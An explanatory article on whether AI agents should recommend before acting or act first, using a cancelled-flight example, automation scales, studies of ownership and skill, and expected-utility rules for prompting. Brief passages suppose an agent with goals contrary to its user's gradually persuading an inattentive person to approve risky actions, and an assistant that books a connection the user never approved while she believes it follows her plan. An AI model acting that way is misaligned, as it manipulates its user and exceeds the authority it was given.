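# AI assistants that recommend before they act: guidance, automation and who owns the decision

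## What it means for an assistant to act on someone's behalf

An AI assistant is a program built around a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. For some years, most assistants only answered questions, and people acted on the answers themselves. Many assistants can now also act, for example by sending a message, buying a ticket or editing a file. Such an assistant is an agent, an AI system that carries out steps itself as well as producing text. Its makers have to decide how much it does before consulting the person it works for. It can propose a step and wait for an answer, take the step and report afterwards, or follow one of many arrangements in between.

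### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own can only write text. To turn one into an agent, a developer places it inside an ordinary program and gives it tools, which are functions the program can run on request, such as searching for flights, reading a calendar or charging a card. The model receives the person's goal and a description of the tools, then writes a request for one of them. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next, so the agent can detect that a fare has gone or a command has failed. The model chooses its next step based on that result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in September 2025 that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In a longer account that Willison quotes with approval, the agent can also pause for a person's feedback, and developers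 commonly set a maximum number of rounds.

A developer who wants the person to have a say can add a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one particular action, after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. The loop doesn't require this step. The program handles looking up a flight and paying for it in the same way unless someone has marked the payment as needing approval.

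An AI agent can take many actions between two human messages. The best figures come from software, where agents are most common. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code. Each user message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. These figures combine only roughly, since one is a mean and the other a median from a different sample, but an agent that kept up such a pace would take hundreds of actions an hour. Users still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, though only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, based on a model's classification of the transcripts.

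### Why the default matters

A default is what happens when a person expresses no choice. *Social Care Insurance*, a review of why people take up insurance, gives the standard example, which comes from Madrian and Shea's work on a pension scheme. A year after joining, 86% of new staff were in the scheme if their employer had enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% if they had to enrol themselves. Both groups were free to switch. Columbia Business School's summary of 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, reports that when there are two options, people choose the preselected one about 27% more, although the effect varies a lot between studies. *Framing the Default*, a paper on how the wording of a choice alters this effect, gives three explanations from the earlier literature: leaving a default takes effort, people read it as a recommendation from whoever set it, and they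 tend to keep things as they are.

It seems reasonable to expect the same of an assistant's settings, though most of this research concerned choices that people make once or rarely, such as an employee's choice about a pension on joining. A default for whether an agent asks before acting applies at every step, so one setting that a user never opened may govern several hundred actions in a morning. If the default is to ask, the user has to answer the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that asking would no longer be the usual setting, reports that developers face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day.

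When Claude Code still asked for approval by default, Anthropic found that newer users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. People moved away from the default as they gained experience, but slowly and far from completely. The figures don't distinguish people who preferred to be asked from people who had simply left the setting alone.

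Users may not know what the default is. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) audited AI products and found that only 40% of the privacy settings and actions it examined had a documented default state. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most relied on frequent prompts, but ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked through a remote browser, gave users no way to approve or refuse what it did there. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by users of the agent OpenClaw, argues that developers should ship a narrow default and let users widen it, but concedes that it has no evidence that a narrower default would have prevented an incident.

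### A cancelled flight

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's 7 a.m. flight from Chicago to Boston at ten the night before. She has a meeting in Boston at 1 p.m. Her assistant can see her email and calendar and can pay with her card. It finds an early connection through Philadelphia on the same airline at no extra charge, a later nonstop that would get her there twenty minutes after the meeting starts, and an 8 a.m. nonstop on another airline for $240. She could also take a refund and join the meeting by video. The assistant could respond in four ways.

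| What the assistant does | What the traveller does | If she has gone to bed |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the alternatives | Compares them, picks one and books it | She has no flight |
| Recommends one and says why | Takes the advice or leaves it, and books for herself | She has no flight |
| Recommends one and books it after a yes | Agrees, refuses or asks for something else | She has no flight, and the seat may sell |
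| Books one and reports | Reads the report and cancels if she objects | She has a flight that she did not choose |

Working systems make much the same distinctions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where the user can give an agent different levels of permission. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", it acts for itself but needs confirmation for the more consequential actions, and at "autopilot" it needs none. A person can also set different permissions for different kinds of action. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants sorted kinds of action under "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never". One of the items was an optional travel add-on that the user had not requested. The traveller might let her assistant accept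 free alternatives but require it to ask before spending $240.

The right choice depends partly on things the assistant may have no record of, such as whether the meeting can start late or the client would be just as happy with video. It also depends on rules that make some steps hard to take back. According to the US Department of Transportation, a passenger whose airline cancels her flight is entitled to a refund if she does not accept rebooking. Fox Business' *Delayed or canceled flight?* explains that she is no longer eligible if she takes the airline's alternative flight. An assistant that accepts the Philadelphia connection at midnight may therefore have given up her refund before she wakes and decides to stay at home. Not answering an offer can also have a legal meaning. The Federal Register (2024) records that the trade group Airlines for America urged the department not to make airlines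 treat an unanswered offer of another flight as a choice not to fly.

At least one airline already uses "book it and report". Gatemand (2026), in *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking*, writes that American Airlines' system has been moving passengers off flights they could still make, with no human checking its work. According to Elliott (2026), in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*, the system is three years old and only the well-publicised complaints are new. The system acts for the airline, and a passenger's own assistant would have different reasons for choosing a seat. United has banned AI agents from booking on customers' behalf, according to Stoltz (2026), in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, so a traveller's assistant could list and recommend United flights, but she would have to book them herself.

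### Four senses of owning a decision

When an assistant recommends the eight o'clock flight, the traveller taps yes, and the assistant books it, it is hard to say whether she owns the decision. People use "own" for a feeling about acting, a feeling about a thing, a fact about causes and an obligation, and these don't always occur together.

Sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects. People can have this feeling about actions they did not perform. In an experiment by Wegner and colleagues, participants wore a smock and stood with their arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the arms they saw, particularly when they heard each movement announced beforehand. Yet the movements were not theirs, and they would not have had to answer for anything the hands did.

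*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), which recounts that experiment, also examines the reverse situation, in which a person really does set a computer going. In the second study, participants pressed a key, the computer spoke the word "left" or "right", and a figure on the screen moved that way to win or lose points. People tend to perceive an event as closer in time to their own action when they feel that they caused it, so participants estimated the short intervals between events. Their estimates showed this compression for the computer's spoken command but not for the movement that followed. Yet when asked directly, participants mostly said that they had caused the movement, provided they had picked the direction themselves. Sense of agency thus has an instinctive layer and a considered one, and the two can differ.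 It is uncertain how far this result applies to an overnight booking, which is very different from pressing a key and seeing a figure move half a second later.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something, such as a text, a goal or a decision, is one's own. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a paper on AI-generated aids to behaviour change, it can grow out of perceived control, intimate knowledge and the effort a person has put in. Because the last two don't depend on control, a person can still feel ownership without it. If the traveller had spent months planning a holiday and the airline moved one leg of it overnight, she would still think of it as her trip, including the new leg, although she did not make the change, could not have affected it and owes nobody an explanation for it.

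Approving an AI's work does not always make it feel like one's own. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like theirs and one that did not. Respondents tended not to see work as theirs when they had only approved what the AI suggested. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. The survey had 52 complete responses, largely from heavy users in the researchers' own networks, so it is better evidence that this happens than of how often it does.

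Actual influence is the extent to which the decision would have differed had the person, or the assistant, leaned the other way, regardless of what either of them feels. The traveller's six-year-old, who is coming along, gets sick on early flights. The assistant read this in an old email, so it passes over the Philadelphia connection. If the child were fine on early flights, the booking would have been different. She therefore influenced the decision, even though she is asleep while it is made, does not regard the itinerary as hers, and nobody will hold her responsible for it.

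To measure an assistant's influence on a decision, one has to change which option the assistant favours and see whether the decision changes too. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what causes what. Each practitioner analysed data with an AI agent and recommended a policy. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the practitioners chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half nevertheless rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible, but the coin flips had settled much of the analysis, and asking the practitioners about ownership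 would not have revealed this.

Responsibility is being the one who must answer for a decision, morally or legally. A manager might inherit a team whose previous head gave the assistant a standing permission, meaning approval given once for a class of future actions, to rebook staff after cancellations. On her first night, the assistant puts an employee on a $900 flight, and in the morning the finance department asks her to explain it. She must answer for the booking because that duty came with her job, even though she did not feel herself do anything, does not think of the booking as hers and had no effect on it. A respondent to the survey by Wei and colleagues was in a milder version of this position. They had AI-written code that they barely understood and did not feel responsible for, but might one day have to repair.

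### Skill

"Owning" does not cover whether the person could do the task, or judge it, without the assistant, and that matters too. Wei and colleagues found that people tended to feel more ownership of tasks they were less sure they could do alone. Of their respondents, 42% said they could definitely have done their high-ownership task without AI, while 63% said so of the task they disowned. Two respondents who could not draw had long wanted to make illustrated books. They directed the pictures and felt that the results were theirs, but that does not mean they can draw now.

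People who rely on an assistant can lose a skill or never learn it. Losing an ability through lack of practice is called deskilling. A traveller who used to know which connections are too tight and which fares can be changed may no longer know after three years of approving an assistant's suggestions. Her nephew, who booked his first flight through an assistant, never learned these things. Both would be stuck if the assistant failed, but a researcher would need different evidence to show the effect in each case. The aunt would have to be tested before and after she used the assistant. The nephew had no skill to test beforehand, so he would have to be compared with beginners who learned without one. He is also less likely to notice that anything is missing, because he has never managed alone.

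A person needs some ability at a task to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, even when the assistant is working well. In its study of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people whom its model rated as novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. The comparison held the kind of work and its estimated value constant, but the study was observational, so people who know a subject may also differ in other ways.

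When the assistant asks before booking, the traveller gets an opportunity to decide. That is separate from whether she feels in control, thinks of the itinerary as hers, changes which flight the assistant books, must answer for the choice, or could still have made it without help. Asking also has drawbacks. The message may arrive at midnight, the seat may sell while the assistant waits, and each new request needs her attention again. Which aspects of her role in the decision does a recommendation protect, and with what drawbacks?

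## How recommending first differs from acting first

A recommendation-first assistant proposes a consequential step by default and waits for the person to accept, change or decline it. An automation-first assistant takes the step by default, and the person steers it by setting limits beforehand or correcting it afterwards. Both may run on the same model with the same tools and pick the same flight for a traveller. If the traveller doesn't answer, the recommendation-first assistant leaves the flight unbooked, while the automation-first assistant books it and reports afterwards. Either default can have exceptions. For example, a traveller can tell a recommendation-first assistant to accept free rebookings without asking, and it will still ask before taking other consequential steps.

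Both definitions depend on the word "consequential", since neither kind of assistant asks before a trivial step such as reading a timetable. In *Designing For Agentic AI*, a guide for product designers, Yocco would require a preview before any step that is irreversible, moves money in any amount, shares information with others or makes a significant change that the user can't easily undo. Paying $240 for a seat meets that test, but other steps are less clear, such as telling a client that the traveller might be late. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent may have trouble working out which actions are consequential. An assistant designed to recommend first can therefore still act without asking if it classes a step as minor and its user would not.

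### Four stages of a decision

Engineers and psychologists studied how to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

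For the cancelled flight, gathering means reading the airline's notice, the calendar and the list of available seats. Analysing means working out that the later nonstop would arrive twenty minutes after the meeting starts. Selecting means choosing the eight o'clock flight, and carrying out means paying for it. Both kinds of assistant do the first three steps, but a recommendation-first assistant waits for the user's answer before paying, while an automation-first assistant pays without waiting.

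Recommending first automates more of the decision than the word "recommend" may suggest. The traveller receives a finished choice. She can refuse it, but to choose for herself she would have to go back to the list of flights and either repeat the assistant's analysis or trust it. She also depends on the information it gathered. If it never considered that she could join the meeting by video, she will be deciding only between flights. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and here the traveller judges a proposal instead of comparing flights.

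### Ten levels and five roles

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on operating underwater vehicles remotely. As Parasuraman and colleagues worded its ten levels in 2000, the computer offers no help at level 1, a full set of alternatives at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. It acts and always informs the person at level 7, informs them only if they ask at level 8, and informs them only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it does everything and ignores the person.

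The line between recommending first and acting first falls between levels 5 and 6. At both levels, the person can see the proposal before anything happens and can stop it. If the person doesn't respond, the system does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

One drawback of using a single scale is that its levels describe different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern how far the computer narrows the choice, levels 5 and 6 concern who authorises the action, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the person is told afterwards. The scale also omits undoing an action, and it implies that more automation always means less human control, which critics have disputed. A traveller who wrote careful limits for an assistant at level 7 may have shaped her booking more than one who approves whatever an assistant at level 5 suggests. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions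 more seriously than expected.

Feng and colleagues describe the user's part instead of the machine's. Their scale has five roles, which they illustrate with one imaginary agent and one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022:

- As an **operator**, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request.
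- As a **collaborator**, the user edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some of the work, such as the data analysis, and can take over the rest at any time.
- As a **consultant**, the user comments on the plan and the findings, and the agent makes the changes.
- As an **approver**, the user can see the plan, but the agent contacts them only when it needs something it can't supply, such as a password or a signature on a consequential action.
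- As an **observer**, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

The model, the tools and the request stay the same throughout. Feng and colleagues use the example to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. Designers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. The test they propose for assigning an autonomy level separates autonomy from capability less clearly. An evaluator first runs the agent without a user, then adds user involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. An agent that must wait for approval would fail the first round, but so would one that wasn't capable enough, and both could get the same rating.

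An agent can recommend first with users in different roles. It does so when it suggests an action to an operator and waits, and when it stops for an approver before a payment. The roles differ in how early the person enters the decision. In the example, the agent asks a consultant what the report should be like, but shows an approver a format it has already picked. An assistant treating the traveller as a consultant would ask "How much does it matter that you are there in person?", while one treating her as an approver would ask "Book the 8 a.m. for $240?" She decides whether to book in both cases, but only her answer to the first question can affect which flight the assistant selects.

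The names of the roles can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, compares several scales. In one, the "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, while in another it is the user, who works with an agent that has taken the lead.

Some organisations now attach rules to the roles. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that a company builds for its own use, adopts all five roles and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises. However, Feng and colleagues give a reason not to judge risk by the level of autonomy alone. An agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to one that can do so after a simple approval from its user. Requiring approval makes an agent safer only to the extent that users would sometimes refuse it.

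### The forms that products use

Designers can involve a person in many ways. The table places seven of them on both scales, using the cancelled flight as the example. The placements are approximate, particularly for undo, which neither scale includes.

| Form | What the assistant does | If the traveller does not respond | Level (1 to 10) | Nearest user role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options without a ranking | Lists the flights by departure time | Nothing happens | 2 or 3 | Operator |
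| Single recommendation | Names one flight and gives its reasons | Nothing happens | 4 | Operator |
| Plan approval | Sets out every step and asks for one answer | No step begins | 5 | Collaborator or consultant |
| Permission prompt | Asks before one action, such as the payment | That action does not run | 5 | Approver |
| Time window for a veto | Announces the booking and waits ten minutes | The booking goes ahead | 6 | Between approver and observer |
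| Action with undo | Books, reports and offers to reverse it | The booking stands | 7 | Between approver and observer |
| Standing permission | Books any flight of a kind she approved earlier | The booking goes ahead | 7 to 9, depending on what it reports | Observer for that kind of flight |

Yocco illustrates several of these forms with a travel assistant. When the airline cancels a 10:05 flight, the assistant proposes a four-step plan: cancel the booking and process the refund, book a 2:30 nonstop, tell the hotel about the late arrival, and email the new itinerary to the traveller and her assistant. She can proceed, edit the plan or handle it herself. In another version, she has already approved same-day nonstop rebooking, so the assistant books the flight, tells her what it did and why, and offers an undo button. Yocco also describes a dial with four settings, from only pointing out problems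 to acting alone on pre-approved tasks. A user could choose different settings for scheduling meetings and sending email.

The two versions of the flight example are consistent only if a standing permission counts as consent. Rebooking involves money, so Yocco's rule requires a preview, but in the second version the traveller doesn't get one. Her earlier approval has to replace the preview, and whether it can depends on what she had in mind when she gave it. She may have been thinking of a delay at lunchtime and not considered a flight that lands after her meeting.

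Undoing an action doesn't always restore the situation it changed. Yocco recommends showing how long undo remains available, for instance fifteen minutes. But cancelling the new booking doesn't bring back a seat that has since sold, and it may not restore a refund that the traveller lost by accepting another flight.

Yocco suggests that users should accept more than 85% of plans without editing them, and that a company should stop automating a task if users undo more than 5% of the automated actions. These are working targets, not research findings, and inattentive users would make both easier to meet. The guide also includes a more direct test of attention, which checks whether participants can list a plan's steps ten seconds after the plan disappears from the screen.

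### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant fills in the airline's rebooking form and leaves the traveller to press "submit". This is recommending first, because the airline receives nothing until she acts. Yet that one press may accept a dozen choices, including the seat, the insurance and whether the airline may share her phone number, and she will probably check only the flight and the price. If the website stores entries as the assistant types them, the assistant has also disclosed her details without asking her, even though the booking is still only a recommendation.

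An assistant that shows a ranked list of flights with the top one already selected could be recommending first or acting first. If the traveller has to press "book", it is recommending, but if a line under the list reads "We will book the selected flight at midnight", it is acting first and giving the traveller until then to veto the booking. The two screens could otherwise look identical, so a designer or regulator can't classify a product from a picture of its interface.

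An assistant that asks for a one-tap yes in a phone notification meets the requirement to wait, but it may not meet the full definition, under which the person can accept, change or decline the recommendation. A traveller who sees only "Yes" and "No" can turn down the $240 flight, but she can't ask for the video call without opening the assistant and starting again. At midnight, tapping "Yes" is the easiest way to get the problem dealt with. The lack of an option to change the recommendation is visible in the design, but it would take studies of approvals to find out how much attention people give such a tap.

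The hardest case is a plan whose steps change after the person has approved it. Suppose the traveller accepts Yocco's four-step plan. The assistant cancels her old booking and then finds that the 2:30 nonstop has sold out. It could book a 4:45 with a connection, or stop and ask her while she has no flight. Her approval covers a substitute only if it fits the description she agreed to. If the plan was to book "the next nonstop with a free seat", she has approved a nonstop at four but not a connection. If the plan gave only a flight number, she has not approved any substitute.

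An assistant that takes the connection anyway has switched to acting first while the traveller believes it is following her plan. Designers can make this less likely by writing limits into the plan, such as a latest arrival time and a highest price, and by having the assistant secure the new seat before it gives up the old one. Further changes are harder to foresee, and Feng and colleagues leave open what an agent should do when one change a user requests sets off a series of others.

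### The argument for recommending first

The case for making recommendation the default has four premises:

1. People should settle consequential decisions about their own affairs.
2. Someone who can accept or decline a recommendation does settle them.
3. An assistant that acts unasked weakens a person's ownership of the result and their skill.
4. That loss outweighs the time and accuracy gained by acting unasked.

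If all four claims are true, an assistant should by default propose consequential steps and wait. The first two are not enough. Recommending first lets people settle their affairs, but they might also do so by setting limits and letting the assistant work within them. The claim about ownership and skill is needed to show that something is lost when the assistant acts, and the claim about weight is needed to show that the loss matters enough to justify the delay.

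There are two reasons to think people should make their own consequential decisions. One is that they know things the assistant doesn't, such as whether a meeting can start late. This reason weakens as assistants gain access to more of a person's records and get better at using them. The other is that the person has to live with the result, which would be true even if the assistant knew everything. In *AI4People*, a set of ethical recommendations for Europe, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) warn against handing over decisions that should stay "at least partly subject to human supervision and choice". They add that people who delegate such decisions may also lose the ability to monitor a system and repair the harm it does.

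Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes text for the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Under this text, the AI is an advisor, "not a decision-maker", but should give a recommendation if the user wants one and has supplied enough context. This is close to recommending first, but the proposal concerns conversations in which someone has asked for advice, and so has already shown that they mean to decide. Someone who tells an agent to "sort out my flight" may want the agent to decide.

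The claim that a person settles a decision by accepting or declining a recommendation depends partly on how people behave. It fails if they approve without looking, or if the recommendation largely determines what they choose. The effects on ownership and skill also need to be tested with evidence. The objection to the first premise, however, would hold no matter how attentive and skilled the person was.

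### Choosing to delegate

Deciding to leave a decision to someone else is also a decision. The traveller might say that she settled the matter when she told her assistant to rebook her without waking her. If the assistant wakes her anyway, out of respect for her right to choose, it overrides the choice she already made.

Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, argues that an institution that makes people choose when they would rather not may be acting paternalistically, because it puts its own view of what is good for them above theirs. He distinguishes requiring people to choose from asking them to choose while letting them accept a default instead, which he thinks is often attractive. An assistant's prompt with an "always do this" button lets users opt out of choosing, but a prompt that nobody can turn off requires a choice and so needs a stronger justification.

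Floridi and colleagues also allow for people choosing to delegate. They liken a system that steers people in ways they have chosen for themselves to a dieter's earlier decision not to buy chocolate, and regard this as the only kind of nudging that preserves autonomy. Their example is a whole society choosing how to cut emissions, but the same reasoning applies to a traveller who sets a rule for her own assistant.

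The objection is sound, so the first premise has to change: people should make the consequential decisions about their own affairs or choose who makes them. The revised premise rules out an assistant that always asks before acting, even when its user doesn't want it to. It leaves open what an assistant should do by default, when the user has expressed no wish either way. A user who never opened the settings has not chosen to delegate. A delegation counts as her own decision only if she made it herself, understood roughly what it covered and could withdraw it.

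A user who leaves either setting unchanged has not actively chosen it, but how she finds out about it differs. With an assistant that recommends first, she learns from the first prompt that there is a decision to make, and she can then delegate others like it. With one that acts first, she may not learn that she had delegated anything until the booking arrives. This is a reason to ask at least once about each kind of consequential step, but not to ask every time.

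Futurium's *The Interposition Problem*, a contribution to a European Commission discussion forum and not the Commission's own position, argues that nobody should delegate certain actions to an agent. These actions are fully irreversible and help make people who they are, such as ending an important relationship, taking a medical decision with permanent effects or making a public statement when the stakes are high. The proposal explains well why someone might resent an assistant that ended a friendship for them. It is less convincing as a strict limit, because it includes irrevocable financial commitments only above a threshold that the user specifies, so users would partly decide for themselves what they may not delegate. People also already appoint others to make medical decisions for them and to sign contracts in their name. Those others are human beings who can answer for what they do,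 which may be the more important difference.

### The case for acting first

People who favour acting first can accept the revised premise but disagree about what the traveller wanted to settle. She wants to be in Boston by one o'clock without spending a fortune, and may not care which airline takes her. On this view, she made her decision when she gave the assistant its goal and limits, and whenever it asks her another question, it hands back work she was trying to get rid of. Floridi and colleagues compare automating mundane tasks to the washing machine, which freed time for other things. They also argue that people can delegate some of their agency without ending up with less overall. A traveller who sleeps through the rebooking may be better prepared for the decisions she has to make at the meeting. For the same reason, they consider the underuse of AI harmful to society, even when it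 comes from good intentions.

Asking the user first can also make the result worse, even when the delay does no harm. Feng and colleagues point out that if the information is too complex for the user to follow, the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They suggest that a developer might be able to demonstrate this in some settings, but they don't offer an experiment that does. For example, a tired traveller might reject a tight connection that the assistant had correctly judged to be safe. When a task involves many small choices with little at stake, they think an agent that makes most of them itself will save effort without much risk.

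Requests for approval also carry risks. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and about an agent with goals contrary to its user's that gradually persuades an inattentive person to approve risky actions. A spending limit enforced by the program doesn't depend on the user's attention. A tired person might approve a $900 purchase, but an assistant with a $300 limit can't make it. Anyone who defends asking as a safeguard therefore has to compare it with enforced limits and a working undo, not with an unrestricted assistant.

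An automation-first assistant can let its user set limits, reverse a booking and tell it to do better next time, so a common criticism of agents whose users can only observe need not apply to it. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, partly because simple errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. Still, limits cover only what the person thought of in advance. The traveller may have capped the price and forgotten that accepting a flight could cost her a refund. Correcting the assistant afterwards is too late for a step that can't be undone, and she has to notice that something went wrong. If the assistant had proposed the flight first, she would have seen it while she could still refuse it.

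Both sides can agree that the assistant may read timetables freely, should follow a delegation the user actually made, and should not do something irreversible on a guess. They disagree about consequential steps for which the user has left no instructions. Sunstein holds that whether to make people decide or let them rely on a default depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. For the traveller, the burden is being woken at midnight, and the harm is waking up with the wrong ticket.

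## When asking is worth the interruption

Decision theory offers a standard way to work out whether an assistant should interrupt someone. The designer assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights it by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total, called its expected utility. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this method to LookOut, a scheduling program that could do nothing, ask or act.

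### LookOut's two thresholds

LookOut worked alongside Microsoft's email program, Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to check her calendar or make an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it was in between, LookOut asked whether she wanted help.

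The thresholds follow from the values of the outcomes. The values below are invented, on a scale from zero to one.

| | She wants to schedule | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If *p* is the probability that she wants to schedule, acting is worth *p* on average, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.25*p*, and doing nothing is worth 0.7 − 0.4*p*. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below about 0.15, acting is best above 0.8, and asking is best in between. An assistant that knew what she wanted would never ask, because acting is better if she wants to schedule and doing nothing is better if she doesn't. Asking helps an uncertain assistant because the result is tolerable in either case.

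The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, a failure to help does more harm, and the threshold for acting falls. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

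Even when LookOut acted, it left a draft for the user to edit and save, so if it guessed wrong she had to do little more than close a window. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the most likely week. It was therefore a recommendation-first assistant even when its confidence was highest. An agent that pays for flights can use the same calculation, but its mistakes have worse consequences.

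### A rule for one booking

A simpler version suits an assistant that has already chosen a step and must decide whether to run it or ask permission. Let *p* be the probability that the step is right, *L* the loss if a wrong step runs, *k* the loss from asking, and *c* the catch rate, the share of wrong steps the person stops when asked.

Acting without asking loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Asking always costs *k*, and the person also lets some wrong proposals through, which adds (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L*. Subtracting one total from the other shows that asking is cheaper when

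(1 − *p*)*cL* > *k*

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents. Asking prevents a loss only if the proposal is wrong and the person notices.

Suppose the assistant has a 95% chance of being right about the 8 a.m. flight, a wrong booking would cost the traveller $200, and answering the prompt takes $2 worth of her time. Booking without asking loses $10 on average. If she catches a fraction *c* of wrong proposals, asking saves *c* times $10, so it is worthwhile only if *c* is above 0.2. If a wrong booking would cost her $2,000, perhaps because she would miss signing a contract, the average loss rises to $100, and asking is worthwhile if she catches more than one wrong proposal in fifty.

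| Chance the step is right | Loss if it is wrong | Cost of asking | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $200 | $2 | Above 20% |
| 95% | $2,000 | $2 | Above 2% |
| 80% | $200 | $2 | Above 5% |
| 99% | $200 | $2 | Even 100% only breaks even |
| 95% | $200 | $20 | No catch rate is high enough |

Researchers have measured a catch rate of 13.6%. At that rate, the prompt about the $200 loss would save $1.36 and cost $2, while the prompt about the $2,000 loss would save $13.60.

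The last row could describe waking her at midnight. The assistant might wait until morning instead, but then *k* has to include the cost of delay. If there is a 10% chance that the seat sells overnight and the next one costs $150 more, waiting adds an expected $15, which is more than the $10 that even a perfectly attentive traveller could save.

The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, so an overconfident assistant will ask too seldom. If it puts its chance of being right at 95% when the true figure is 80%, it will ask only if the catch rate is at least 20%, although 5% would be enough.

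### When people refuse good proposals

So far the rule assumes that the traveller accepts every good proposal. If she sometimes refuses one, asking has a further cost. Let *f* be the share of right proposals that she refuses and *R* the loss from each refusal. Asking then pays when

(1 − *p*)*cL* > *k* + *pfR*

If she refuses one good flight in twenty and each refusal costs her $100, asking costs another $4.75 on average. The catch rate needed to justify asking then rises from 20% to 67.5% for the $200 loss, but only to about 7% for the $2,000 loss.

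The best-known evidence on whether people's corrections outweigh their mistaken refusals comes from experiments on earlier AI systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone.

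The average combines opposite effects. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where people were better, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations compared with people alone. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same interface for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When classifying images of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

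From these percentages, we can partly work out how well people reviewed the AI's answers. For every 100 bird images, the AI alone got 27 wrong and people working with it got 10 wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors, or 63%. For every 100 hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least four of the AI's correct answers, and more if they also corrected some errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

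The results varied greatly between experiments, and the AI systems were much weaker than today's agents. If the pattern still holds, giving a human the final say will lower accuracy in more tasks as AI improves. Explaining the AI's suggestion or showing its confidence made no significant difference, so designers can't count on either to solve the problem. Dividing the task might work better, with the AI doing only the parts it is better at, but only three of the experiments assigned the parts in advance, too few to establish a gain.

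These experiments also apply only in part to a traveller's choices, because the right flight depends partly on what she wants, while a bird's species is the same whoever looks at the picture. If the assistant has better data on delays, the evidence is a reason to doubt her judgement about whether a connection is too tight. It is a much weaker reason to doubt her when she says she would rather join the meeting by video.

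### Attention that other prompts have used up

The rule doesn't account for earlier prompts, but both the cost of asking and the catch rate can depend on how many there were. Suppose the traveller catches 30% of wrong proposals in the morning but only 10% after fifty prompts. A prompt about a possible $200 loss is worth sending in the morning, when it saves $3 on average, but not after fifty prompts, when it saves $1.

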